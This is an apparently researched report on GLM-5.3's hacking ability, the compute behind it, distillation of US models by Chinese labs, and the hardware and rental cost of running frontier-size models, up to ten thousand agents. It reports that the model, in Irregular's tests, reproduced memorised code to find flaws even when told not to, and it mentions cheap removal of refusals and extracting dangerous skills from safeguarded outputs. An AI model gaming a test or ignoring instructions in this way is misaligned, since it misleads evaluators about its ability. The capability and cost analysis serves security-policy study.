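GLM-5.3 performed almost as well in Anthropic's tests as Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Kumari reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four and GLM-5.2 in none. Tom's Hardware adds that Mythos Preview succeeded in 6%, and that two other prominent open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded in none. Four successes are enough to show that GLM-5.3 can sometimes take full control of a program, but far too few to show how it compares with Mythos Preview.

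Tests like ExploitBench use publicly known flaws, so a model may have read about the flaw, the fix or even the finished attack during training. To investigate this, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported something the model had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

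Those results make a high score on finding flaws in well-known software weaker evidence of skill. They matter less for Irregular's other test, because memory of old source code wouldn't help much in its 13 simulated attacks, where the model had to move through a network in stages and recover when an approach failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored nine out of ten in a separate assessment whose scenarios were not identical.

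Anthropic also had human researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, according to Kumari, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The model is unlikely to have memorized that attack, although the researchers were there to help. The Japanese institute's test is more limited because it ran the JavaScript engine without the protections that surround it in a real browser. A top score therefore doesn't show that a model could break into a user's computer.

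Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models vary. On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the gap at about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap using a combined index of cyber tests kept by the research group Epoch AI. The choice of tests probably explains some of the difference. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. His analysis predates GLM-5.2 and covers general ability, but it is a good reason to distrust the narrowest estimates.

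CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the older model's cyber ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. Zhipu was therefore about four months behind in both June and August, so two months of post-training on an unchanged base had improved the model about as much as the American frontier advanced in the same period.

### How much compute did the training take?

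None of these results shows that the gain took little compute. The GLM-5.3 model card gives no figure for post-training compute, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence.

Start with the arithmetic. Reinforcement learning combines inference and training, so it takes about 2 + 6 = 8 operations per active parameter per token if the training program uses each attempt once. A long programming or hacking attempt might run to 100,000 tokens. A million of them on a model of GLM-5's size would take

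8 × (40 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 0.5% of GLM-5's pretraining compute, or 18,000 GPU-hours at 50% utilisation. Ten million attempts would take about 5%. Real runs use more compute, partly because developers throw away many experiments.

There was time for a much larger run. Between the release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June and the announcement of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 1,000 H100s running continuously would have supplied about 1.4 million GPU-hours, nearly 40% of what pretraining GLM-5 would have taken on the same chips. Zhipu may have used far fewer chips, or started before June. SemiAnalysis reports Zhipu's claim that better engineering raised its reinforcement learning throughput more than 2.3 times, which suggests that this training used enough compute to be worth making more efficient.

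Other developers have published more. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported in a 2025 *Nature* paper that turning an existing base model into its reasoning model R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and cost $294,000. It had reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the base model, so the extra training added roughly 5%. By contrast, when the American company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.

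The share runs from about 5% to about 100% in the two best-known cases, and Heim and Koessler's 1% for typical fine-tuning looks out of date for frontier models. "Low compute" fairly describes fine-tuning on a billion tokens or trying to teach a model one narrow skill, but it doesn't describe what xAI did and may not describe GLM-5.3. A run of several hundred thousand GPU-hours still uses much less compute than pretraining and reinforcement learning together, but it needs hundreds of chips for weeks. No small group has publicly shown a gain like Zhipu's on a small budget.

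Further training needs skilled engineers as well as chips. Constellation Research quotes Zhipu's announcement that it built tasks resembling "real units of expert work". Engineers have to design thousands of environments for such tasks and write checkers that the model can't cheat. Irregular's experience with remembered code shows how easily a model can get around the intended task.

Reinforcement learning is also less tied to one large cluster than pretraining. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, and the chips that do this don't need to exchange data constantly with the chips that adjust the weights. The training system described in *GLM-5* separates the two jobs so that neither waits for the other. A developer could in principle spread the generation over several ordinary data centres, and a regulator who looked only for very large clusters could miss much of the run.

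An attacker who wants a model with GLM-5.3's hacking skill does not need to train one, since Zhipu has already paid for the training and published the model. Removing its refusals costs a few thousand dollars.

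## How much can a developer gain by training on a stronger model's outputs?

Developers can't download the strongest models, because their owners sell only the output, but they can train their own models on that output, which is called distillation. During 2026, American companies and security agencies accused at least seven Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale, and China's government rejected the accusations. Few people doubt that distillation works, but estimates of how much a developer gains from it differ widely.

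### How an answer becomes training data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match all of a larger "teacher" model's probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders can collect only the text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argues that "synthetic data" is a better description of what people now call distillation.

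A developer sends many requests to the teacher, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest by supervised fine-tuning. In a 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, published in The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

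The teacher can also generate tasks for the student to practise on, clean raw data, or grade the student's work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, which would supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

A teacher model's most useful output is its reasoning, the long working that recent models write before they answer. Developers of closed models usually hide it. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on. He adds that distilled models sometimes claim to be Claude because they have learned phrases that recurred in their training text.

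### What passes to the student

DeepSeek provided a good public example when it used its reasoning model R1 to teach several smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
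| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about ten points of its teacher on every test. The smallest kept most of the teacher's ability on the easier maths but lost most of it on the science questions, where guessing scores 25%. This suggests that distillation transfers problem-solving methods more easily than a large store of facts, which a small model has less room for. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small models, which are distilled from its bigger ones, also tend to do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. The table doesn't include the students' scores before distillation, so it shows how close they came to R1 but not how much they gained.

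Coding and tool use should also transfer well, because the skill is visible in the text. A record of a model fixing a program shows which command it ran, what error came back and what it tried next. Anthropic says all three campaigns it described in February targeted Claude's reasoning, tool use or coding. Lambert expects the biggest gains when a laboratory enters a subject where it has little capability of its own. His example is a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead.

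Distillation is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning because a teacher's attempts don't show what the student would have done or which mistakes it needs to stop making. The student therefore has to generate its own attempts, and Lambert points out in Interconnects that this takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, describes distilled data as mainly a way to get this process started. A few examples from a stronger model can give the student its first successes, but a developer can do without them. Beren recalls that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with no reasoning examples, which worked but was less efficient and gave slightly odd results. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, so he knows the technique first-hand but has some reason to play it down.

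A stronger teacher model also doesn't always produce a better student. Lambert reports that the teams behind two of the leading fully open reasoning datasets had a very hard time switching to the strongest available teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked best. Sometimes the teacher's data makes the student worse, and nobody can reliably predict when.

### Can a student match its teacher?

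In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. The memorandum, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists as NSTM-4, states that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they seem comparable on selected tests and cost far less.

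Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true. He had tested Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and its alleged teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, on ten simulated break-ins, using vulnerabilities that his group had found but not published, so neither model could have memorized them. GLM-5.1 did better, though refusals may account for some of the difference, since Claude turns down some hacking requests. Ten scenarios are also very few, and two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both beat GLM-5.1.

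The memorandum and Lebovic's result are compatible if imitation is only part of a student's training. A model that only copied its teacher would be unlikely to overtake it across the board, but one that also has its own pretraining and reinforcement learning can do better in particular areas. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus.

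### What a campaign costs in compute

Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. It gave no token counts. Lambert guesses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and at the low end of his range the sum is

(1.6 × 10^7) exchanges × 10^4 tokens = 1.6 × 10^11 tokens

This is 0.6% of the 27 trillion tokens that Zhipu used to pretrain GLM-5, or about 1.5% at the high end. Both figures may overstate the amount of new text, because in a long coding session the software resends the earlier conversation with each request.

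A developer needs more than the text, however. Suppose a developer trains a model of GLM-5's size, with 40 billion active parameters, in one pass over all 160 billion tokens.

| Step | FLOP | H100 GPU-hours at 50% utilisation | Who supplies the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 6.5–6.8 × 10^24 | 3.6–3.8 million | the student's developer |
| Running the teacher, if it is the same size | 1.3 × 10^22 | 7,200 | the teacher's owner |
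| Running the teacher, if it is ten times larger | 1.3 × 10^23 | 72,000 | the teacher's owner |
| Training the student on the answers | 3.8 × 10^22 | 22,000 | the student's developer |
| Reinforcement learning, ten million attempts | 3.2 × 10^23 | 180,000 | the student's developer |

The rows for the teacher are only illustrations, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, and models generate text less efficiently than the table assumes. But distillation takes very little of the student developer's compute. Training on the answers would take ten H100s 90 days and cost about $43,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining the student would take about 170 times as much compute. The table also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could copy the results.

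Someone who starts from a published model avoids the pretraining row altogether. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek taught its Qwen students with about 4 billion tokens, from 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each. For the 32-billion-parameter student, one pass through that data takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

or about 430 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $900. This is within reach of a small group, provided that somebody else has already pretrained the student.

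### What the accusers have published

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models) and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts because it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It identified the companies through technical records, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within a day. OpenAI and Google also reported campaigns that month, and one attempt on Google's Gemini involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

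Later counts are much higher. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a September report in which Anthropic linked Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July alone. At 10,000 tokens each, these would total 1.5 trillion tokens, or 5% to 6% of GLM-5's main pretraining corpus. DeepSeek's count was 12.1 million in fourteen days of July, eighty times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February, so calculations based on the February figures are already out of date. But Alibaba employs many programmers, and some of its exchanges may have been ordinary work. The US agencies say, for instance, that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development.

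In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

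The details in the advisory don't establish this. A few billion tokens can teach a small model a good deal, as the Qwen students show, but they are a tiny fraction of a large model's training data. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its base model V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so at best the agencies mean later versions of R1 and V3. For Moonshot, they list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert concluded in August that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to matter for K3.

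The agencies' argument about costs is stronger. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the cost of data, which the agencies argue makes it misleading.

Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September of distilling its models on a wide scale. The American companies making such accusations sell access to closed models, ban customers from using the output to build competitors, and are losing some business to cheap Chinese alternatives. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls. These interests don't make the figures false, and several companies with different records have described the same pattern. But SCSP, an American think tank that is itself worried about distillation, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that nobody has independently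 verified the counts.

The Reuters review relies on what Chinese organisations themselves wrote. Reuters found that Chinese universities and companies openly use American models to make training data, and that some have built software to automate the work. Official policy encourages distillation as a way of making AI cheaper, but Reuters found no government instruction to distil American models in particular. Most of the review's worked examples involve training a fairly small model on one skill, so they can't show how much the most advanced Chinese models have gained from distillation.

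### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that American firms had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. The ministry also objected that US security agencies were serving private commercial interests, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

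The counter-charge has a factual basis. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, and Sequoia regards Thinking Machines' use of the text as lawful. The American complaint concerns false accounts and broken terms of service, and the agencies call distillation generally legitimate. The ministry addressed the technique in its answer but said little about the accounts.

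The double-standards charge is fairer when it is about the data used to train the American models. Beren argues that Western laboratories distil too, but from people, by paying companies such as Scale and Mercor to have experts write out their reasoning. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which advocates sanctions, acknowledges that American companies trained on text scraped from the internet, often in ways that may have broken the law.

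### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that the government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said distillation was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing doesn't fit the official's view well. SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an Epoch AI index that combines more than fifty tests. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then widened to about nine by November 2025. So most of the narrowing came before or around late 2024, when the agencies' account begins, and the gap widened during 2025, when they say all six companies were distilling or starting to. Chinese developers may have copied American models earlier without anyone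 counting it. SCSP warns that such a chart can't separate copying from China's own progress.

The most useful estimate comes from Epoch AI, which asked how much of the compute gap distillation could close for companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute, roughly where many Chinese developers stand. On individual tests, matching the distilled Qwen models without distillation would have taken several times more pretraining compute for the science questions and orders of magnitude more for the easier maths. The evidence on broad ability was thinner. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats that figure as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but probably doesn't close it.

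Lambert is more sceptical. In February he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the MiniMax and Moonshot data could meaningfully improve those companies' post-training, since Olmo 3 had used only 20 billion tokens of comparable examples, but he didn't consider it crucial. By August he believed distillation was becoming less important because reinforcement learning now contributed more to final performance. Anthropic published much larger counts in September, which would change his estimate of volume but not his argument about reinforcement learning.

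Wildeford and Bearman, who favour a tough response, concede in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed". They also worry that copying makes China's independent ability look greater than it is.

If Chinese laboratories lost access to stronger models' outputs, Beren expects they would hire Chinese experts instead, at greater expense. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with their own data. These predictions may soon be partly tested, because Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, the next generation of Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind. A small change would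 support Beren and Lambert, although developers may already have stored a lot of text and can still train on other models' outputs.

On present evidence, the agencies' claim is overstated. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers months of work and much compute in particular subjects, but they still need large training runs of their own.

### Do dangerous skills transfer?

A stronger model's refusals should limit what a weaker model can learn from its outputs about weapons or hacking, but they don't prevent it entirely. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model closed about 40% of the gap with a stronger model on a test of dangerous chemistry, even though the stronger model's safeguards were working. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate a weakness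 that affects its own product. The result covers only one subject, and a chemistry test doesn't show what a person could do in a laboratory.

In hacking, the worry is more indirect. Nothing in Anthropic's February account suggests that the three companies were after attack skills, but the coding and tool use they wanted for ordinary commercial purposes are also a large part of what a hacker needs. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic counted more than 3.4 million exchanges by Zhipu over seventeen days in June and July 2026, around the time the company was turning GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. At 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 34 billion tokens, more than Olmo 3's whole set of fine-tuning examples. Zhipu attributes its model's gains to post-training, which could include distilled data. Nobody has shown that distilled data contributed to the hacking scores, and Lambert's argument about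 reinforcement learning suggests that Zhipu's own training produced most of the improvement.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Copying a teacher's useful answers doesn't copy its refusals, so the student's developer has to do its own safety training. The developer may well do this, as Zhipu did for GLM-5.3, but once the weights are public, anyone can easily remove the refusals.

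### Does distillation weaken the case for chip controls?

Commentators disagree about what distillation means for chip controls. Just Security argues that distillation undercuts the controls through software. The controls are supposed to preserve America's advantage in compute, but a Chinese company can now obtain the results of that compute without owning the chips. Lambert similarly calls distillation a shortcut to more compute and thinks accessing a banned model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of GPUs. Anthropic concludes that distillation strengthens the case for controls because extraction at scale also requires advanced chips.

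Taken literally, Anthropic's reason is weak. The student's developer needs almost no hardware to collect the answers, because the teacher runs on chips supplied by its owner or a cloud company. Training on 160 billion tokens takes about ten H100s for three months. Even the far larger volume that Anthropic linked to Alibaba would take under a hundred H100s for the same period, for a student of GLM-5's size. Controls strict enough to prevent this would also prevent a company from doing almost anything else.

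The argument is much stronger when applied to the rest of the student model's training, because pretraining and reinforcement learning take millions of GPU-hours and distilled text is of little use without them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American think tank IAPS, similarly describes distillation as a partial way around the controls, but one that still depends on compute.

Some arithmetic shows why both can be true. Suppose an American company has ten times the compute of a Chinese rival, and distillation lets the rival do as well as if it had three times its actual compute. The effective gap falls from tenfold to a little over threefold. If tighter controls widened the real gap to thirtyfold, the effective gap would be tenfold. Distillation makes the controls less powerful, but each further restriction still has an effect. The factor of three only illustrates Epoch AI's "several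 times"; the true figure may shrink as reinforcement learning grows, and it could vary by subject. Someone who needs a single narrow skill can save far more compute than someone trying to match a frontier model at everything, so controls protect least against a developer who has one specific dangerous purpose and starts from a good open-weight model.

Anthropic also argues that people wrongly treat the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that the controls have failed. If much of that progress came from copying, it is weaker evidence that China can manage without American chips. But the controls are meant to delay access to dangerous capabilities, and a capability acquired early by copying is as dangerous as one acquired by invention. So the more of China's progress Anthropic attributes to distillation, the larger the gap it describes in the policy it supports. American companies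 can close part of this gap themselves, by checking who their customers are or keeping their strongest models off the market, but they have no such power over Chinese research.

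## What hardware does it take to run a frontier-size model?

Someone who has removed a model's refusals, or trained it further, still has to run it. Sastry and colleagues guessed in 2024 that one copy of a large model would need a few dozen chips, but GLM-5.3 runs on eight. The number of chips depends on how much memory the weights and the text the model is working on take up, and on how fast the chips can read their memory.

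### Fitting the weights into memory

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so

memory for weights = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1,500 GB at 16 bits each. Most people run a smaller, quantised version, in which each weight is rounded to fit into fewer bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16, and the file stores a scale for each block of weights, which the chip uses to recover approximate weights. Rounding to 8 bits usually causes almost no loss of quality. The loss at 4 bits is often still small, but it grows quickly below that.

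| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB |

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip one generation behind its Blackwell chips, has 141 GB of memory, so a standard eight-chip server has 1,128 GB. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, recommends eight H200s for the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3 and four for the 4-bit version.

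The model's mixture-of-experts design greatly reduces computation, but it saves no memory, so it doesn't lower these figures. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, 75 of the model's 78 layers have 256 parallel blocks each, and a given token uses only eight of them, plus one that every token shares. The next token may need a different eight, so all 256 have to stay in memory.

Tom's Hardware reported that GLM-5.3's weights take 306 GB at 8 bits, less than half the calculated size, but that figure is for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Pan, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Locally*, gives 306 GiB (329 GB) for Flash's 8-bit weights, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* confirms that the model has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. Pan runs a company that sells home servers and admits that its own product can't run the model. Tom's Hardware seems to have combined Flash's memory requirement with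 the full model's speed requirement, so the hardware it describes fits neither model.

### Memory for the working text

While a model generates text, the software keeps a record for every token in the input and output so far, because recalculating all of it for each new token would be far too slow. Engineers call this record the key-value cache. Ayoub, Fama and colleagues, in *Serving GLM-5.2 for Agentic Workloads on llm-d*, measured it on H200s for GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3. They work at the software company Red Hat and at IBM. The cache takes 576 bytes per layer for each token, so

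576 bytes × 78 layers ≈ 45,000 bytes per token

An input of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes about 45 GB. This is unusually little because the model stores its record of the input in compressed form. Common designs would need an estimated 7 to 57 times as much.

A server with 375 GB left after loading the weights holds far fewer than the eight million tokens that could fit in theory, because chips that share the work also keep duplicate data and need memory for other things. Ayoub and colleagues found that the simplest arrangement on one eight-chip server copies the cache onto every chip and has room for 598,000 tokens. Dividing the work differently raised that to 1.77 million.

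The workload came from 219 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which the median request from the main agent had 195,000 tokens of input and 317 of output. One server can therefore hold the cached text of three such agents with the simplest arrangement, or nine with the better one. While an agent waits for something else to finish, its cache can be moved to the server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper. Moving it back took a median of 8.4 seconds, compared with 14.8 seconds to recalculate it.

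### Memory bandwidth and speed

To generate a token, the chips have to read every active weight from memory. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data they can read per second, and it limits the speed of a single stream of text:

bandwidth needed = active parameters × bytes per weight × tokens per second

For GLM-5.3 at 8 bits and 100 tokens a second, that is

(40 × 10^9) × 1 × 100 = 4 × 10^12 bytes per second, or 4 TB/s

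At 4 bits, the requirement would be 2 TB/s. Zhipu gave the figure of 40 billion active parameters for GLM-5 and hasn't restated it for GLM-5.3. Ayoub and colleagues use 39 billion. Lambda, an American cloud company, gives 32 billion, which would lower the requirement by a fifth.

An H200 can read its memory at 4.8 TB/s, so a single chip would be fast enough if the model fitted on it. The other seven chips in the server are there mainly for their memory, but their extra speed also lets the server work on many requests at once.

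The formula applies to a model that reads its weights once for each token, but software can now produce more than one token per reading. GLM-5.3 has an extra component that predicts the next few tokens with little compute, and the full model then checks all the predictions in one pass. In tests by Ayoub and colleagues, each pass produced about 2.95 tokens and the median time between tokens roughly halved.

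Bandwidth matters less and computing speed matters more when the model is reading its input, because the chips can process many input tokens together. Coding agents read a lot. At the highest load that Ayoub and colleagues tested on 64 chips, input made up 98.6% of all tokens served. The system had already processed most of that input in an earlier turn and could retrieve it from the cache.

### What a server costs

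Tom's Hardware puts the purchase price of eight H200s in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* uses rental prices of $1.22 to $2.05 per chip per hour, depending on the type of supplier. The rental company GMI Cloud advertises $2.60, and Spheron charged $4.87 on 27 November 2026 ($38.96 for an eight-chip server). Renting an eight-chip server therefore costs about $10 to $39 an hour. At the $2.71 per chip that Ayoub and colleagues assume, it costs about $22 an hour, or $190,000 for a year of continuous use.

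Tom's Hardware calculates that generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, and suggests that the expense may be the biggest hurdle for attackers. The estimate assumes the server produces a single stream of text at 100 tokens a second. Lambda got 1,454 tokens a second from one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips by running 32 requests at once, which would finish the same job in 19 hours. On 64 H200s, Ayoub and colleagues reached 6,281 output tokens a second while the system also took in nearly 70 tokens of input for each one it produced. At that rate, 100 million output tokens would cost about $770, less than a tenth of the Tom's Hardware estimate. The $8,422 figure is right only for someone whose work can't be split into parallel requests and who leaves most of the server idle.

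SemiAnalysis's results for the H200 are less impressive, at 572 tokens a second per chip, counting both input and output. The test used requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. If a server of eight H200s keeps up that rate, about 510 of its 4,576 tokens a second are output, enough for ten simultaneous users. At 30 tokens a second per user, it could serve 23.

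### From one user to ten thousand agents

Ayoub and colleagues tested up to 128 simulated users, each with one request always in progress, on 64 H200s. Each user received about 37 tokens a second. In another test, with pauses between turns as in real sessions, 32 H200s handled 400 conversations at once, but those conversations were shorter and the median wait for the first token of a reply was 22 seconds. The table's figures are these results scaled in proportion, with one agent counted as one simulated user and an assumed price of $2.71 per chip per hour.

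| Operation | H200s | Rent per hour | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user with a server of their own | 8 | $22 | $520 |
| 400 agents, slow replies and shorter inputs | 32 | $87 | $2,100 |
| 400 agents, fast replies and long inputs | 200 | $542 | $13,000 |
| 10,000 agents, fast replies and long inputs | 5,000 | $13,550 | $325,000 |

Each agent may need more computing capacity than this. In the Claude Code sessions, more than half of the requests came from helper agents that the main agent had started, usually seven at a time. When an agent delegates this much, the system has to handle several of its requests at once.

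A hobbyist couldn't pay for 400 agents for long, but an organised criminal group with a good income could, and it wouldn't need to run them day and night. Thirty-two chips fill four servers, which is an ordinary order for a cloud company, and even 200 chips would be a modest order.

A state running 10,000 agents would need 5,000 H200s, costing about $119 million a year. The chips would draw about 6 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for H100s. This is nearly three times as many chips as pretraining GLM-5 in 90 days would take, so chip controls can limit how many agents a country runs. But their combined speed is only about 5 × 10^18 operations per second, a twentieth of the level at which the revoked US executive order required owners to report a cluster.

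Newer chips would reduce the number needed. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5* gives 2,792 tokens a second for the B200 and 2,988 for the B300, roughly five times the H200's 572 on the same chat test. Part of the gap comes from quantisation, since the newer chips ran a 4-bit version of the model and the H200 an 8-bit one. If the same ratio held for agents, 10,000 agents would need about a thousand B300s.

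### Older chips and Chinese chips

The H200 results show that a chip doesn't need to be the newest to run a model of this size. Someone with slower chips can use more of them, at a higher cost in electricity and rent. A rule that denies a buyer the best chips therefore makes each token more expensive but doesn't stop the buyer from running the model.

Software can be a bigger obstacle than speed. According to Pan, one of the main programs for serving GLM-5.3-Flash supports only Nvidia chips from the H100 and H200 generation onward. But within ten days of the model's release, a user on Hugging Face, the website where Zhipu publishes its models, had Flash running on two L40S cards, which are cheaper Nvidia products with 48 GB of memory each. Most of the weights sat in the machine's 768 GB of ordinary memory, and the user had to change several lines of other people's software. The setup produced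 18 tokens a second for one stream and about 64 in total when many requests ran together, a small fraction of what a proper server delivers.

There is much less evidence on Chinese chips. Zhipu lists software for running GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, so it evidently expects customers to use them. gmagazine reports that Flash was available anonymously as Ox Alpha for a week before its release, and that it ran entirely on Chinese chips during that time. Pan cites a chart from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that Ox Alpha processed 23.2 trillion tokens between 20 and 25 August. If both accounts are right, the Chinese chips processed about 45 million tokens a second. At the rates Ayoub and colleagues measured for the larger GLM-5.2, that would have needed thousands of H200s. Flash would have needed somewhat fewer.

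That would be good evidence that Chinese chips can serve such models in volume. It wouldn't show how many chips Zhipu needed or how much electricity they used, and gmagazine gives no evidence of its own for the claim. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5.3* ranks only Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X, and no Chinese chips. Until somebody publishes measurements of Chinese chips serving GLM-5.3, estimates of how far they trail are guesses.

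### What fits on a home computer

Epoch AI estimated, from data ending in August 2025, that the abilities of the best models become available on a single gaming card within 6 to 12 months. One such card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, sold for under $2,500. Its 32 GB of memory can hold about 60 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with no room left for the text being processed. The largest models in Epoch AI's comparison have about 33 billion parameters.

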